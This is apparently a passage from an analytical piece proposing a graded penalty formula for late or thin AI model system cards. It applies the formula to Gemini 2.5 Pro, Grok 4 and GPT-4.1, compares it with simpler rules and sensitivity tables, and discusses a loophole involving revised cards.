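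GPT-4.1 gets a penalty of 1 if the scorer decides that it needed a card, and 0 if the scorer accepts OpenAI's exemption. Grok 4's penalty was 1 every day from 9 July to 19 August 2025. When its card appeared after 42 days, the penalty fell to 0.65, of which 0.35 was for lateness. Here *c* is again 0.4, to isolate the effect of timing. The same card would have had a penalty of 0.30 on launch day and 0.80 on day 60 or later.

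The table scores the three models under this formula and two simpler rules. The launch-day rule gives a penalty of 1 to any model without a card at the clock start and never removes it. The snapshot rule gives a penalty of 1 only if no card exists at the cut-off. The upper rows cover all three models and start the clock at first public access. The lower rows use Google's clock start and OpenAI's exemption instead. xAI gave no reason for its delay, so the treatment of Grok 4 is the same in both sets of rows.

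| Coverage and clock | Rule | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All covered, first public access | Graded formula | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1 |
| All covered, first public access | Launch day, yes or no | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All covered, first public access | Snapshot on 17 July 2025 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All covered, first public access | Snapshot on 8 November 2025 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Companies' own terms | Graded formula | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0 |
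| Companies' own terms | Launch day, yes or no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Companies' own terms | Snapshot on 8 November 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With full coverage, only the graded formula gives the three lapses different scores. The launch-day rule scores them equally, and the snapshot rule gives Grok 4 the same score as GPT-4.1 in July and the same score as Gemini in November. On the companies' own terms, GPT-4.1 moves from last place to first under the graded formula, although OpenAI published less about it than the other two companies did about their models. The November snapshot then shows no lapses.

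### Changing the 60 days and the weights

The 60-day scale and the equal weights for lateness and thinness are judgment calls, so the next table varies both. It also adds a second score for Grok 4 with *c* at 0.6, because 0.4 is probably too low for a card with dangerous-capability results and comparisons with human experts.

| Version of the formula | Gemini 2.5 Pro (*c* = 0.4) | Grok 4 (*c* = 0.4) | Grok 4 (*c* = 0.6) |
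|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, equal weights | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 30 days, equal weights | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 90 days, equal weights | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 180 days, equal weights | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 60 days, lateness 30%, thinness 70% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 60 days, lateness 70%, thinness 30% | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

If the two cards are equally complete, Gemini does better in every row because its card came sooner. If Grok 4's card gets 0.6, the order depends on the settings. With equal weights, Gemini stays ahead on any scale between 28 and 99 days. Above 100 days, Grok 4 moves ahead because its 20 extra days of delay matter less than its fuller card. Below about 27 days, Grok 4 is also ahead, because both cards are at or near the maximum for lateness and content determines the order. On the 60-day scale, Gemini stays ahead only if lateness carries more than 37.5% of the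 weight.

GPT-4.1 scores 1 or 0 in every version, depending on the coverage decision, while Gemini's score varies by 0.31 across the whole table. A scorer with limited time should therefore work on the coverage rule before tuning the formula.

The weights also determine how much delay a company can trade for a better card. With 60 days and equal weights, each day of delay lowers the score by 0.5/60, or about 0.008, the same as losing 1.7 percentage points of completeness. A company that could raise its card's completeness from 0.4 to 0.7 by waiting less than 18 days would improve its score by waiting. Under a launch-day rule, no improvement makes up for even one day's delay. Because the daily deduction is small, disputes over dates hardly affect the score. TIME counts 22 days for OpenAI's Deep Research card, while the published dates are 23 days apart. That difference changes the score by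 0.008 under the formula, but it could decide the result under a rule with a fixed limit.

The formula has a loophole for revised cards. According to TIME, Google published detailed test results, including on hacking, in its update of 28 April, 34 days after the release. Suppose that the update raised *c* from 0.4 to 0.7. If the scorer uses the date of the first version and the content of the latest, the penalty drops from 0.48 to 0.33. But a company could then post an empty card on launch day, fill it in a month later and receive a penalty of only 0.15. If the scorer grades only the first version, the company has no reason to improve it.

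Averaging the share of the card that is missing on each of the first 60 days would close the loophole. For Gemini, everything is missing for 22 days, 60% for the next 12 and 30% for the last 26, which gives (22 + 7.2 + 7.8)/60 = 0.62. A developer would gain nothing by publishing an empty card on launch day, and each improvement would count from the day it appeared. But a card published after day 60 would score the same as no card, so the scorer would have to reserve some credit for cards published later. The scorer would also need archived copies of every version.
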